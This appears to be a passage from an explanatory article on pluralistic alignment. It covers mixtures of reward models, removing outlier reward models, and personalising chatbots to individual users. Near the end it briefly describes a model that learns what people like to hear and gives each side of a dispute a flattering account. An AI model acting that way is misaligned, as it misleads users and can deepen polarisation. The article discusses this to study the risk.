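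They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model-generated scores in place of human raters. Sets of two to four reward models matched the observed shares better than any single model that always sides with the majority. Such a model is easy to beat, because it predicts 100 percent agreement even when raters split 51 to 49. A better test would compare language models trained with the two approaches, but the experiments only used the reward models to rank existing answers.

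Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much accuracy overall. This could keep out the raters who want a chatbot to insult people. But their definition of an outlier depends on how often a reward model disagrees with the population. If raters split 95 to 5 the same way on every question, a reward model that represents the 5 percent disagrees with a random rater 95 percent of the time, while the best possible model disagrees only 5 percent of the time. The minority's reward model would count as an outlier, and removing it would bring back majority rule.

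Developers can train one language model for each reward model, then show users an answer from every model, merge the answers into one, let each user pick a model, or choose a model at random according to its weight. The random choice gives groups their proportional shares, but it has the same weaknesses as following a random rater. Matching people's pairwise comparisons also doesn't guarantee that the right share of models will rank a given answer first, because those comparisons don't determine how many people rank it first, as in the earlier example with B.

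### One model for each person

Letting users pick a model avoids much of the conflict. If the 100 questions concern how each user likes their own answers written, the 51 and the 49 can all get what they want every time. Full personalisation adapts the model to each individual. Few people supply enough ratings to train a model of their own, so these methods usually describe each user's tastes as scores on the same few dimensions and estimate those scores from a handful of the user's choices.

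The main worry is that a model which learns what people like to hear will keep producing it. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward models partly because extreme personalisation could create echo chambers and deepen polarisation. Personalisation could also create new blocs if a chatbot gives everyone on one side of a dispute the same flattering account of it.

Personalisation also can't settle questions that need one answer for everyone. Whether a bridge is safe doesn't depend on who asks. If a user wants help making a poison, matching the user's preferences ignores the interests of the people it might harm. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on some contested subjects than trying to mirror the population, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can hide a bias.

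Other decisions have no neutral option. An AI system that helps a hospital allocate kidneys can't give one kidney to two patients, even if two groups of citizens disagree about who should come first. The groups could take turns, with each group's priorities deciding its share of the cases. But two patients with the same needs might then be treated differently only because of which group's turn it was.
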